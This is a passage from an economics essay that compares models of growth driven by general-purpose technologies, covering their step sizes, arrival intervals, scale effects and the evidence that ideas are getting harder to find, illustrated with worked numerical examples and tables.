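where ln is the natural logarithm, which converts a total multiple into continuously compounded growth. With steps of 1.5 every thirty years, the average is 0.405 / 30, or 1.35% a year. Population is constant, so this is also the growth of output per person.

The cost of inventing a component doesn't appear in the formula, and neither do ε, the markup or the share of people in research. They affect the depth and length of the slump and the level of output. Effects within the cycle seldom have a simple formula, so *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* runs simulations over a wide range of parameter values and analyzes the results statistically. The effect on average growth needs no simulation because, as long as the cycle keeps repeating, it depends only on the step size and the interval, which the model takes as given.

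In this model, better research tools permanently raise the level of output but not its growth rate. Suppose researchers become permanently twice as productive, and a tenth of the workforce still does research for 24 years of each cycle. The next GPT then gets 240 components instead of 120. Producers switch to it after eight years instead of sixteen, and output triples by the end of the cycle, an average growth rate of 3.7% a year. The following GPT also gets 240 components, but the one it replaces has just as many, so the first phase again lasts sixteen years and average growth returns to 1.35%. Output remains twice what it would otherwise have been.

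### Larger steps and shorter intervals

One unusually good GPT has a similar effect. If a single step is 2 instead of 1.5, output doubles over that cycle and growth averages 2.3% a year. The slump is also shorter, because producers switch once 60 components are ready, which takes researchers twelve years. When later steps return to 1.5, growth falls back to 1.35%, but output remains one third higher than it would have been. A permanent rise to 2.3% requires every later GPT to be a step of 2 as well.

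Halving the interval between GPTs to fifteen years doubles the long-run average growth rate to 2.7%, but output is lower at first. In the example, a new GPT needs sixteen years of research before anyone uses it, and its successor now arrives after fifteen. If researchers then turn to the successor, producers skip the first GPT and switch to the second in about year 26. From then on, research never pauses, and each GPT gets 75 components instead of 120 because there is less time to develop them. Output in year 30 is 127, compared with 150 on the old timetable. By year 60 it is 285, compared with 225, and the gap keeps widening.

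| Change in year 0 | Average growth, first 30 years | Average growth in the long run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35% | 1.35% | Steady average growth |
| One step of 2, then 1.5 again | 2.3% | 1.35% | Level effect of 33% |
| Every step is 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | Permanent rise |
| A GPT every 15 years | 0.8% | 2.7% | Permanent rise |
| Research twice as productive | 3.7% | 1.35% | Level effect of 100% |
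| One last GPT, then no more | 1.35% | 0% | Growth ends |

Skipping a GPT doesn't reduce long-run growth in the Helpman–Trajtenberg model because the model makes the strong assumption that each GPT is 1.5 times better than the last, even if nobody used the last one. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, users' inventions improve the GPT, so a technology that nobody used would hardly improve. Use has no such effect in the Helpman–Trajtenberg model. Average growth equals the rate at which the best available GPT improves, and that rate is set outside the model.

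The last row of the table follows from the fall in profit per component as inventors add components. Suppose component makers together earn 100 a year in profit, a new component costs 20 to develop, and investors want a return of 5%. Each component then has to earn 1 a year. With 50 components on the market, each earns 2, so inventors keep adding more. At 100 components, each earns 1 and research stops. Output then stays constant until another GPT arrives. Petsas likewise reports that long-run growth in this model is zero without new GPTs.

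A single GPT has a level effect, and an endless sequence of them sustains growth. The model allows a permanent rise in the growth rate only if the steps become larger or more frequent for good, and it doesn't explain why they would. Later authors have tried to explain the timing, including Eriksson and Lindh (1997), in *Growth Cycles with Technology Shifts and Externalities*, and Schiess and Wehrli. In Schiess and Wehrli's model, GPTs arrive at ever shorter intervals as applied knowledge accumulates.

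### Changing the assumptions

Sustained growth depends on steps that don't keep shrinking, since even an endless series of gains, each half the size of the last, adds up to a limited total. Bekar and colleagues describe a 2003 model by van Zon, Fortune and Kronenberg in which each GPT adds less than the one before and long-run growth approaches zero, and consider the shrinking impact contrary to the facts. But Helpman and Trajtenberg's constant step is also an assumption about technologies that nobody has invented yet, and their equations don't give a reason for it.

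The result that growth is zero without new GPTs also depends on a constant population. Suppose population grows by 1% a year. A larger market supports more components, and a larger workforce can develop them, so N also grows by 1% a year in the long run. With ε at 1, output per person grows at the same rate, even if the economy uses the same GPT forever. In the research equation, β is 1 and the model is semi-endogenous. A new GPT every thirty years would add 1.35 percentage points, for total growth of 2.35% a year. A single GPT still has only a level effect, because the 1% doesn't depend on how good the GPT is.

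Another objection, from Petsas, is that with a growing population the cycles in this model become shorter and eventually disappear. This happens if a GPT needs a fixed number of components before producers switch to it. With 1% population growth, each cycle has about 35% more researchers than the last, so the time they need to develop 80 components falls from 16 years to 12, then to 9 and then to 6.5. But in the production function above, the new GPT has to catch up with the old one's set of components, which also grows by 35% per cycle, so the first phase shortens to about twelve years and stays there. Whether or not the cycles die out, the GPTs contribute the same 1.35 points to average growth.

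A change in how research works would alter the conclusion much more. The example assumes that the hundredth component takes as much labour to invent as the first. Suppose instead that each component makes the next one easier to invent, so that doubling N doubles the number of components each researcher develops in a year. This is the knife-edge case of the research equation, where β is exactly zero. A single GPT could then support growth for ever, and one that made its researchers more productive would raise the growth rate permanently, but only if inventors never ran short of useful components.

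Critics have mostly focused on the slump. Bekar and colleagues argue that early models of this kind were designed to produce one, using assumptions that conflict with what historians know about technology. In these models, only one GPT is in use at a time, so the whole economy rises and falls with it. Everyone also recognises a new GPT on arrival and can predict its value over its whole life. In reality, several GPTs are usually in use together, and it can take decades to learn whether an invention will become one. They give the example of the electronic computer, which in 1950 was clearly not yet a GPT.

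These criticisms matter for the two phases, but much less for the long-run average. Suppose half of the economy's spending goes to goods that use one series of GPTs and half to goods that use another. Both series improve by a factor of 1.5 every thirty years, and the second runs fifteen years behind the first. When one half is in its slump, the other is often growing quickly, so total output fluctuates less, but its average growth is still 1.35% a year. A 2011 model by Carlaw and Lipsey, which Bekar and colleagues also discuss, has many overlapping GPTs whose makers can't foresee their effects. In most of its simulations, no slump appears in the aggregate figures. Growth still slows and eventually stops if the modellers prevent new GPTs from arriving, and it resumes when they allow them again.

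### Adoption sector by sector

In the simplest version of the 1994 model, all producers switch to the new GPT at the same time. In the 1996 sequel, sectors differ and adopt the GPT at different times, and each adoption starts a two-phase cycle. Once every sector has adopted, they all resume research, and this "second wave" leads to what Helpman and Trajtenberg call "a spell of sustained growth".

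Helpman and Trajtenberg apply the model to the transistor. Makers of hearing aids adopted it first, followed by the radio, computer, car and telecommunications industries, in that order. Helpman and Trajtenberg try to explain this order by how the sectors differ in the model's parameters. The switching condition above suggests that a sector moves early if the new GPT is a large improvement for its purposes, or if the sector has few components for the old technology. The first reason fits hearing aids well, since a wearable device gains a great deal from small parts that use little power. Telephone companies, on the other hand, had a huge network of equipment that already worked together.

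An example with three sectors shows how a second wave can arise. Each sector has 60 components for the old technology, and consumers spend a third of their income on each sector's goods. The new GPT is a step of 3 for sector A, 2 for sector B and 1.5 for sector C. A research staff of constant size develops five components a year. It works on one sector at a time and moves to the next once that sector has ten more components than it needs to switch.

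| Sector | Step size | Components needed to switch | Year of switch | Components after the first wave | Components after the second wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 20 | 4 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 2 | 30 | 12 | 40 | 60 |
| C | 1.5 | 40 | 22 | 50 | 60 |

The first wave takes 24 years. Productivity rises in short bursts after each switch, in years 4 to 6, 12 to 14 and 22 to 24, and doesn't change in between. By the end it is 36% higher, an average growth rate of 1.3% a year. In the second wave, every new component goes to a sector that already uses the GPT, so the component is useful immediately. Productivity grows by 3.6% a year for twelve years and reaches 2.1 times its level before the first wave.

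Helpman and Trajtenberg also simulate how the order of adoption affects welfare. If the sectors in the example adopted the technology in the reverse order, the first wave would still take 24 years and productivity would reach the same final level. But sector A's gain, the largest, would come at the end instead of in the first six years, and people would be worse off in the meantime.

The growth doesn't last, at least if research on components works as it does in the 1994 model. By year 36 each sector in the example has its 60 components, and more would not earn enough to cover their cost, so growth stops until another GPT arrives. The second wave is therefore the later part of a temporary surge, but it could easily look like a permanent rise because it follows two decades of uneven progress and begins only after the technology is in use everywhere.

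Petsas reaches a different result with his model, in which a GPT also spreads gradually from industry to industry. The share of industries that use it follows an S-shaped curve. Once every industry has adopted it, output per person grows at a constant rate that is higher than before, and sustaining that rate requires no further GPT. The result differs because Petsas's GPT raises the productivity of researchers in every industry that adopts it and makes all their later innovations larger, and long-run growth depends on how fast those researchers innovate.

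## Choosing how often new general-purpose technologies arrive

In the Helpman–Trajtenberg model, average growth is the logarithm of the step size, divided by the interval between GPTs, and the modeller sets both in advance. Several later models explain when GPTs arrive instead of fixing the interval. Arrival times alone don't determine the long-run growth rate, because the step size may change with the interval.

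### Shorter intervals, with constant or shrinking steps

Suppose every GPT multiplies output by 1.5, the first interval is 30 years, and each interval is 10% shorter than the last. The intervals are 30 years, 27 years, 24.3 years and so on, and they add up to

30 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 30 / (1 − 0.9) = 300 years

Infinitely many GPTs therefore arrive within 300 years. Growth accelerates without limit and output becomes infinite in year 300, a Type II explosion.

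Suppose the logarithm of the step also shrinks by 10% each time, so the steps are 1.5, 1.44, 1.39 and so on. The logarithm and the wait between GPTs then fall in the same proportion, so growth stays at 1.35% a year. The thirtieth GPT takes seventeen months to arrive and adds 2% to output, so it can hardly be called general-purpose.

| Change in the logarithm of the step at each arrival | Growth in 1st interval | Growth in 10th interval | Growth in 20th interval | Output multiple by year 300 |
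|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35% | 3.5% | 10.0% | Infinite |
| 5% smaller | 1.35% | 2.2% | 3.8% | 3,300 |
| 10% smaller | 1.35% | 1.35% | 1.35% | 58 |
| 15% smaller | 1.35% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 15 |

Every row has the same intervals, yet growth can explode, stay constant or fade. When the logarithm shrinks by 5%, the growth rate still rises without limit as year 300 approaches, but output stays finite.

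None of these rows shows a permanent rise to a new constant rate. For that, the intervals have to shorten and then stop shortening.

### Arrivals as an outcome of research

Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published two relevant models in 1998, but only one makes the arrival of new GPTs depend on research. The other, in *On the Macroeconomic Effects of Major Technological Change*, describes how a GPT spreads after it arrives. Sectors learn from one another's experience, so adoption starts slowly and then accelerates. For example, if the share of sectors using the GPT initially grows by about 20% a year and follows an S-shaped curve, it takes 23 years to go from 1% to 50% and only another 11 to reach 90%. In this model, productivity slows and wage inequality rises during the acceleration, when many sectors are experimenting at once.

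Carlaw and Lipsey (2011), in *Sustained endogenous growth driven by structured and evolving general purpose technologies*, point out that the GPT's arrival is determined outside this model and that the model assumes every sector will have adopted one GPT before the next appears. Faster learning between sectors therefore brings the gains forward without changing average growth over many GPTs.

In the model from Aghion and Howitt's textbook *Endogenous Growth Theory*, innovations arrive at random, at a rate proportional to the amount of labour in research. The model isn't specifically about GPTs, but we can apply it to them. Suppose that 10% of the workforce does research and a GPT with a step of 1.5 arrives every 30 years on average. Raising the share to 15% shortens the average interval to 20 years, and growth rises permanently from 1.35% to 2.03% a year.

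This assumption has the advantage that people can influence when GPTs arrive, as they surely do to some extent. But it requires the twentieth GPT to be no harder to find than the first. If each one instead takes 10% more research than the last and the research workforce is constant, the eleventh interval lasts 78 years and growth has fallen to 0.5%.

### Returning to basic research when profits run out

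Researchers may also stop looking for new GPTs for a while because the current one offers easier profits, as in *The cyclical advancement of drastic technologies* (De Vaal, Yetkiner and van Zon, 2002). In its model, basic research produces new GPTs, such as the microprocessor, and applied research produces the inputs that go with them, such as other hardware and software. Researchers develop the most profitable inputs first, so their pay falls as they move on to the rest. Eventually they expect to earn more from a new GPT than from the next input, and they all return to basic research together.

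The outcome of each round of basic research is

number of new GPTs = b × R × M

where b is the productivity of basic research, R is the number of researchers and M is the number of GPTs that already exist. M therefore grows by the same factor, 1 + bR, in every cycle. The cycles also stay the same length if R is constant. Each batch of new GPTs is larger than the last and needs more applications, but applied research speeds up in proportion to M, which exactly offsets the extra work. The result is steady average growth, much as in the Helpman–Trajtenberg model, but here the length of the cycle follows from what researchers do.

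Suppose bR is 0.5, each cycle has 3 years of basic research and 27 of applied research, and output rises with the two-thirds power of M. (In the model, this exponent depends on the shares of the inputs in production.) Each cycle then raises M by 50% and output by 31%, so output grows by an average of 0.9% a year. If basic research becomes twice as productive, M doubles in each cycle and output rises by 59%. But the new batch is larger relative to the existing stock, so the applied phase lengthens to about 40 years, and average growth rises permanently to only 1.06% a year.

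The model plausibly explains why researchers leave a technology that still works, and why major inventions might come in clusters. Its permanent rise in the growth rate requires M to enter the equation in exact proportion, which is the knife-edge case where β is zero. De Vaal and colleagues justify this by noting that ideas are public goods, so anyone doing basic research can use all the earlier ones. That is a good reason to expect earlier GPTs to help, but it doesn't establish that twice as many would help exactly twice as much. If they help less than that, growth fades unless the number of researchers keeps rising.

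In Horii (2001), *Endogenous Growth and Cycles with a Continuum of Technologies*, firms choose from a continuous range of technologies, with no separate search for GPTs. Developing a product costs less when other firms have experience with the same technology. This encourages firms to cluster on one technology, which becomes a GPT. Once further experience reduces development costs only slightly, firms jump to a much better technology.

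The same economy can also follow a path on which each new firm chooses a slightly better technology than the last and no GPT ever forms. Horii finds that technology tends to improve more slowly on the path with GPTs, although research is cheaper there and firms create more products. Growth lasts on both paths, and neither needs inventions from outside. One assumption behind this is that the usefulness of old experience depends only on the ratio of the new technology's productivity to the old one's. Moving to a technology that is 10% better is then no harder for an advanced economy than for a primitive one.

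### Evolving GPTs without a balanced growth path

Carlaw and Lipsey (2006), in *GPT-Driven, Endogenous Growth*, connect three activities in a loop. Pure research leads to GPTs, applied research uses the GPTs to develop practical knowledge, and that knowledge raises the output of both consumer goods and further pure research. GPTs arrive at random times, and the expected interval between them never changes. But research determines how good each GPT can become, because its potential depends on the stock of pure knowledge when it arrives. In *Towards a Theory of TFP*, Carlaw and Lipsey extend the model and choose parameters that give a new GPT every 30 to 35 periods and growth of about 2%. They don't expect each GPT to make growth faster than the last one did.

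The 2011 version has three classes of GPT, which could stand for power sources, transport and information technology. Each class receives a new GPT every 35 years on average, so the economy gets one about every 12 years. Some research facilities adopt a new GPT at once, others wait until it has improved, and a few may keep the old one indefinitely. A GPT can take more than a century to reach most of its potential. Growth averages between 1.5% and 2% a year, but the economy never settles on a balanced growth path, so the test from the first section has to use averages over many arrivals.

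Carlaw and Lipsey emphasise that growth continues in this model without increasing returns to knowledge. But it does need constant returns all the way round the loop, and they set the relevant exponents to exactly 1. Suppose firms use each GPT to the full before its successor arrives, and ignore the random variation. Doubling the quality of one GPT then doubles the quality of the next, and the steps in quality stay the same size. If the exponent on applied knowledge in pure research is 0.9 instead, the logarithm of each step is 10% smaller than the one before. The intervals between GPTs don't shrink, so growth fades to zero. With a first step of 1.5, GPT quality approaches 58 times its starting level. An exponent of 1.1 makes the steps ever larger, and growth accelerates.

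With the exponents at 1, a lasting increase in research makes every later step larger and so raises average growth permanently, provided the increase includes pure research. In one simulation, Carlaw and Lipsey move all government research funding from pure to applied work. Output is higher than under an even split for about 50 periods, because researchers develop the existing GPTs more intensively. The lack of new GPTs then starts to reduce growth, which eventually reaches zero.

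This approach is realistic in that its GPTs can compete with or complement one another. Its treatment of timing is less satisfying, because more research makes GPTs better but does not make them arrive sooner.

### When applied knowledge brings the next GPT closer

Inventors often make a general-purpose technology (GPT) by combining technologies that already exist. Gutenberg adapted his movable type from the stamps jewellers used to mark their products and his press from the wine press, and paper was already available. *Long-Term Growth Driven by a Sequence of General Purpose Technologies* (Schaefer, Schiess and Wehrli, 2014) uses this example to argue that accumulated applied knowledge should make the next GPT more likely.

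Their economy has a fixed number of products, and firms do research to improve the quality of each one. The current GPT doesn't raise output directly. It makes this research more productive, and B measures by how much. The chance that a product improves in a given year is

p = (πB − rζ) / (πB + ζ)

where π measures the profit from a successful innovation, r is the interest rate and ζ is the cost of research. Each success raises a product's contribution to output by a factor m, so the economy's growth rate is

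growth rate = (m − 1) × p

With their parameter values, m is about 1.034. The expected wait for the next GPT is

expected wait = 1 / (φ × B)

where φ is a constant. Applied knowledge comes in through B, which rises as researchers gain experience with the GPT. When a new GPT arrives, B usually drops, because researchers have no experience with it yet. How far it drops depends on how much of the older knowledge they can still use. A new GPT can thus slow growth for a time and also postpone its own successor.

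The table below, which I calculated from these formulas and the published parameters, separates the frequency of GPTs from the growth they produce.

| B | Chance of improving a product each year | Growth rate | Expected wait for the next GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.2% | 222 years |
| 6 | 31% | 1.1% | 37 years |
| 20 | 62% | 2.1% | 11 years |
| 100 | 89% | 3.0% | 2.2 years |
| 1,000 | 99% | 3.3% | 12 weeks |
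| No limit | 100% | 3.4% | None |

Even if B rose forever and general-purpose technologies arrived every week, growth could not exceed 3.4% a year, because p is a probability and can't be greater than 1.

In practice, B eventually stops trending upward at these parameter values, so growth rises from a very low level and then fluctuates around a roughly constant average. Schaefer and colleagues describe 6 as the upper limit of a GPT's level, but their equation can add as much as 6 to B every year, so B can go well past that. It must do so in the simulation they present as typical, where growth approaches 3%. But B drops whenever a new GPT arrives, and arrivals become more frequent as B rises. By my rough calculation, which ignores random variation, the increases and drops balance when B is around 50. A new GPT then arrives every four or five years, and growth is about 2.7%.

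However, the ceiling depends on the model's assumption that time moves in one-year steps and a product can improve only once per step. If firms could innovate at any moment, as they can in many models of this type, the rate of innovation would be πB/ζ − r, which has no upper limit. With a B of 100, growth would be 28% a year instead of 3%. Whether growth kept accelerating would then depend entirely on whether B kept rising.

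Growth in the model can also continue without a sequence of GPTs. If no more arrive and B stays constant, p is constant too, and output grows at a constant rate forever. A single GPT that permanently raises B therefore permanently raises the growth rate. This happens because each improvement makes the next one harder in exact proportion to the extra profit it brings. If the difficulty rose any faster, growth would slowly decline with B constant.

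### Have arrivals become more frequent?

Schaefer and colleagues take their historical evidence from a list of 24 GPTs that Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar published in 2005. The list begins with the domestication of plants, around 9000 to 8000 BC, and only seven of the GPTs date from before the Middle Ages. Two date from the late eighteenth century, four from the nineteenth and seven from the twentieth, so the average interval between them falls from 50 years to 25 and then to 14.

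The simulations reproduce this acceleration, but they aren't separate evidence for it, because Schaefer and colleagues chose the parameters so that 1,000 simulated runs of the period from 1809 to 2008 would average about 11 GPTs and end with growth close to 2.9%. With the same parameters, the number of GPTs in a single run ranges from 4 to 24, so the one actual history could fit many different arrival rates.

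GPTs are hard to count because they differ from other technologies only by degree, as Bekar and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that some scholars recognise just two or three since the Industrial Revolution: steam, electrification and, more doubtfully, information technology. Even three arrivals give only two intervals, which are too few to establish a trend in how often GPTs arrive.

The totals in the longer list depend on how we group its entries. It counts the motor vehicle separately from the internal combustion engine, the Internet separately from the computer, and lean production separately from mass production. Merging these pairs reduces the twentieth century's total from seven to four, the same as the nineteenth century's. If we also merge the railway and the iron steamship with the steam engine, the nineteenth century's total falls to two and the acceleration reappears.

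Dates are uncertain too. Bekar and colleagues argue that a GPT is an evolving body of knowledge and rarely has a single arrival date. One could date electricity from 1867, when the practical dynamo appeared, or from 1894, the year Jovanovic and Rousseau chose for their comparison with information technology. The record may also be more complete for recent centuries. The list has nothing between iron, around 1200 BC, and the medieval waterwheel. That gap could be real, or it could reflect less detailed knowledge of the period.

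Even a perfect list of the dates when GPTs arrived would leave out the size of each step. If the number of GPTs per century rose from two to four and then to seven, and each step was 50%, growth would rise from 0.8% to 1.6% and then to 2.8% a year. With the same dates, growth would stay at 0.8% if the typical step fell from 50% to 22% and then to 12%.

### Which models permit a permanent rise

| Assumption about arrivals | Long-run growth with constant population | Is a permanent rise possible? |
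|---|---|---|
| GPTs come from outside and sectors learn from one another | Depends on outside arrivals | Only if steps grow or arrivals speed up for outside reasons |
| Arrivals are proportional to research | Constant on average | Yes, with more research |
| Researchers return to basic work when profits fall | Constant on average | Yes, with more or better research |
| Firms cluster on a technology and later switch | Constant on average | Yes, if experience carries over better between technologies |
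| Arrivals are random and research sets their potential | Varies around a stable average | Yes, with more research |
| Applied knowledge raises the chance of a new GPT | Rises, then fluctuates below a ceiling | Yes, even from one GPT |

Every model that permits a permanent rise in the growth rate assumes some exact proportionality that keeps progress from becoming relatively harder as technology advances. If that assumption is weakened and the population is constant, growth fades, even if the rule for when general-purpose technologies (GPTs) arrive stays the same. Whether a permanent rise is possible therefore depends more on how a technology changes the productivity of later research than on whether GPTs arrive through research.

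## Choosing how a technology affects later research

A single GPT can permanently raise the growth rate if it makes all later research more productive, as it does in Petsas's model. Before the GPT arrives, the economy grows at a constant rate because firms do research to improve their industry's product. The firm with the best version leads each industry until a challenger discovers a better one and takes over the market.

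The GPT arrives unexpectedly and spreads from industry to industry. The share of industries that use it, ω, follows

growth rate of ω = δ × (1 − ω)

where δ is the speed of adoption, which the model takes as given. This equation produces an S-shaped curve. If δ is 20% a year, the share takes 46 years to rise from 1% to 99%.

An industry that adopts the GPT gains twice. Its researchers become more productive by a factor μ, and each of its later innovations improves the product by a larger factor, λ. (This λ has nothing to do with the background growth rate in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's equation.) Long-run growth of output per person is

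growth rate = innovation rate × ln(λ)

If an industry innovates every nine years on average, its innovation rate is 0.11 a year. If each innovation is a 20% improvement, growth is 0.11 × ln(1.2) = 0.11 × 0.182, or 2.0% a year.

Two conditions determine how often firms innovate. Every worker either makes goods or does research, and firms add researchers until the expected value of taking over an industry equals the cost of the research. A leader charges λ times its unit cost, so it keeps (λ − 1)/λ of its revenue as profit, which is a sixth when λ is 1.2. Investors discount that profit at the rate ρ, plus the chance that a challenger replaces the leader, minus the population growth n that enlarges the market. Together the conditions give

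innovation rate = [(λ − 1) × μ × m − (ρ − n)] / λ

where m is the number of innovations a year that each industry would have if everyone did research and nobody had the GPT. The table sets m at 0.86, ρ at 5% and n at 1%.

| λ | μ | Innovations per industry per year | Share of workers in research | Growth of output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.110 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.139 | 13.4% | 2.5% |
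| 1.25 | 1 | 0.140 | 16.3% | 3.1% |
| 1.25 | 1.2 | 0.174 | 16.9% | 3.9% |

A GPT that makes researchers 20% more productive raises growth from 2.0% to 2.5%. If it also raises the size of each innovation from 20% to 25%, growth reaches 3.9%, and output per person multiplies by 49 in a century, compared with 7.4 at 2.0% growth. Larger innovations have the stronger effect because each one adds more to output and also earns more profit, which attracts more research.

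Petsas states the general result as Proposition 2. The economy has only two long-run states, one in which no industry has adopted the GPT and one in which every industry has. In the second, firms innovate more often and growth is higher. People spend less on consumption relative to their wages, and each leading firm is worth less per head of population, because challengers can replace it more cheaply. When μ is 1.2, that value is 17% lower.

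The transition between the two states takes time. When the GPT arrives, people cut consumption to finance research, and growth falls in the early stages of adoption. With δ at 20%, growth in the stock market's total value also falls, from 1% a year to almost zero about halfway through, then recovers. The economy may also never fully adopt the GPT, because if everyone expects nobody else to save to finance the research, nobody has a reason to start. Petsas mentions this case in a footnote and sets it aside.

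### What makes the rise permanent

This is a permanent rise by the four-step test. Both λ and μ appear in the formula for long-run growth, and one technology is enough. But the result follows almost directly from the assumption that a GPT improves every later innovation, without limit and without fading. If the benefits to research last only thirty years, the same technology and nearly the same equations produce a large level effect instead. Growth runs at about 3.9% for that time and then returns to 2.0%, leaving output roughly 76% higher than it would otherwise be.

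Past GPTs probably did not all work the way Petsas assumes. If a second GPT brought the same proportional gains in λ and μ, growth would rise from 3.9% to 6.8%, and a third would raise it to 11%. Either most GPTs have little lasting effect on research, or something else has been making research harder at the same time.

Petsas assumes that the difficulty of innovating depends only on population and is proportional to it, so twice the population needs twice the researchers for the same innovation rate. Past innovations don't make the next one harder. Making difficulty depend on population solves a problem that earlier growth models had.

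### The problem of scale effects

The first research-based models, by Paul Romer, by Grossman and Helpman, and by Aghion and Howitt, set β to zero in the research equation, which makes growth proportional to the number of researchers. An awkward consequence is that if the population and the number of researchers both grow by 1% a year, the growth rate doubles every 69 years, from 2% to 4% and then to 8%. Economists call this dependence of growth on the size of the economy a scale effect.

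One person's use of an idea doesn't prevent anyone else from using it, so inventing something costs the same whether it serves a thousand people or a billion. A larger economy can spread that cost over more users and has more people looking for ideas.

In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (1995), Jones tested the prediction against American data. US growth rates show no large, persistent changes, so whatever determines long-run growth can't have changed persistently either, unless several such changes happened to cancel out. Research effort has risen several-fold in the rich countries while productivity growth has stayed level or declined, so it fails this test. Jones's *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) proposed a version of Romer's model with β above zero, in which long-run growth depends on population growth.

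The longer record is less decisive. *Growth* (Jones, 1998), a short review of these models, notes that Michael Kremer found faster growth in larger populations as far back as one million BC. But Kremer's evidence also fits the model with β above zero.

Scale effects also underlie Petsas's objection that population growth makes the cycles in the Helpman–Trajtenberg model vanish. He extends the objection to Aghion and Howitt's version. In his own model, population growth doesn't change the length of the cycle, because the extra researchers only offset the rising difficulty of research, and δ, which doesn't depend on population, sets the pace of adoption.

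### The same kind of technology when ideas get harder to find

Now suppose that difficulty rises with the level of technology instead. As in the trial case for the four-step test, β is 3 and research effort grows by 4% a year, so A grows by 1.33%. These figures are realistic for recent decades; *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, pairs 4% growth in research with 1.25% growth in productivity. A GPT then doubles research productivity, θ. It doesn't matter whether this comes from better research or larger innovations, since both raise the growth that a given research effort produces.

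The growth rate of A immediately doubles to 2.67%, then gradually falls back to its original rate. The table compares this with a fully endogenous economy, in which growth stays at the doubled rate.

| Years after θ doubles | Growth of A, semi-endogenous | A relative to old path | Growth of A, fully endogenous | A relative to old path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.67% | 0% | 2.67% | 0% |
| 10 | 2.01% | +10% | 2.67% | +14% |
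| 25 | 1.63% | +18% | 2.67% | +40% |
| 50 | 1.43% | +23% | 2.67% | +95% |
| 100 | 1.35% | +26% | 2.67% | +279% |
| Long run | 1.33% | +26% | 2.67% | No limit |

In the semi-endogenous economy, A ends up 26% higher, and output per person is 41% higher once capital has adjusted. After ten years, the two economies differ by only four percentage points in the level of A, which would be very hard to detect in real data.

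Gradual adoption makes the surge weaker but leaves the final level the same. If θ doubles industry by industry along the S-shaped curve, with δ at 20%, the growth of A peaks at about 1.9% instead of 2.67%, about thirty years after the first 1% of industries adopt the GPT.

Growth in this economy depends on an ever larger research effort. Young (1998), in *Growth without Scale Effects*, objects that Jones removes the scale effect "only by purging all long-run growth from the model". The objection is fair if research effort stops growing. In the example above without the GPT, the growth of A would then halve to 0.67% within 25 years and fall to 0.27% after a century. Doubling θ at the start of this slowdown would leave A 26% higher in the long run, but growth would still fade to zero. The outcome could differ if θ kept rising or if machines themselves added to the research effort.

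### Spreading research over more products

Young proposes another way to remove the scale effect, based on the museum curator Seabury Gilfillan's observation in the 1930s that inventors often find several different solutions to the same problem. Gilfillan counted twenty ways of doing the job of one of James Watt's steam-engine linkages, and eighteen radically different methods of contraception. A larger market can support more of these alternatives. Each needs its own researchers to keep improving, so a larger economy does more research in total without improving any one product faster.

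Pietro Peretto, Peter Howitt, and Elias Dinopoulos with Peter Thompson developed similar models at about the same time. Suppose 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, ten to each, and each product improves by 2% a year. If the population doubles, and the numbers of researchers and products double with it, each product still has ten researchers and still improves by 2%, so the scale effect on growth disappears. But growth would continue with a constant population, and anything that permanently raised the number of researchers per product, or their productivity, would raise growth permanently. Petsas's assumption about difficulty works the same way.

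In Young's version, however, it matters which research cost a technology lowers. A firm pays

research and set-up cost = f × exp(h × q)

where q is the ratio of the product's new quality to its old quality, f is the general level of costs, and h measures how steeply costs rise with the size of the improvement. The firm weighs the extra cost of a better product against the extra sales. Its best choice works out as

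q = (σ − 1) / h

where σ is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. With σ at 4 and h at 2.94, quality rises by 2.0% in each period. The general level of costs, f, doesn't appear. A GPT that halved it would double the number of products and raise output by 26%, but growth would stay at 2.0%, because new products would absorb the gain. A GPT that lowered h by just 1% would raise growth to 3.1% for good.

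So even in a fully endogenous model, a general improvement in research can have only a level effect. Similarly, Young argues that a subsidy proportional to research spending increases variety but does not affect long-run growth.

### The exact offset

These models require β to be exactly zero within each product line and the number of products to grow in exact proportion to the population. Jones showed what happens when either condition fails, using a model that contains all three families as special cases.

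Suppose β is zero within each product and the population grows by 1% a year, but the number of products grows by only 0.8%. Researchers per product then increase by 0.2% a year. Quality improvement speeds up from 2.0% a year to 2.4% after a century and doubles after about 350 years, so the scale effect returns. If the number of products grows by 1.2% a year instead, quality improvement slows to 1.6% a year after a century and approaches zero. Long-run growth then comes only from the increasing variety of products and depends on population growth, as in a semi-endogenous model.

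If the number of products grows with population but β is positive within each product, research on each product runs into the same difficulty as before, and quality improvement fades.

The numbers above also show that a small failure of the offset takes centuries to matter. Over a few decades, it matters much less than whether β within each product is near zero or near 3.

The offset has some independent support. Petsas cites several reasons for his assumption that research difficulty rises with population. New products may be more expensive to organise, market and transport in a larger economy. Leading firms may also spend more on protecting their profits, for example by making their products harder to copy. These are good reasons for difficulty to increase with population, but not for it to increase in exact proportion. Peretto reviews studies that give more direct support. They find that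 product variety and population tend to grow together, both over time and across countries. This makes the second condition plausible as an approximation but is not evidence for the first.

### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) tested the first condition in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They defined research productivity as productivity growth divided by research effort, and measured research effort as research spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, while productivity growth has fallen by almost half. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41. It halves about every 13 years, which implies a β of 3.4.

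The measure is rough. For instance, it counts spending on music, books and films along with research. But the trend is so large that most of it would remain after reasonable changes to the measure.

The totals alone can't settle the dispute with Young, Peretto and Howitt, because the extra researchers may have been spread over more products. But the US population less than tripled over the period, so if the number of products grew in proportion, researchers per product still increased at least sevenfold. A fully endogenous model would then predict much faster growth.

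To get closer to individual products, Bloom and colleagues looked at particular technologies and firms.

| Case | Period | Annual change in research productivity | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields (two measures) | 1969–2009 | −9.9% and −6.2% | 7.2 and 4.5 |
| Cotton yields (two measures) | 1969–2009 | −3.4% and +1.3% | 2.5 and −0.9 |
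| Sales of listed firms | Three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

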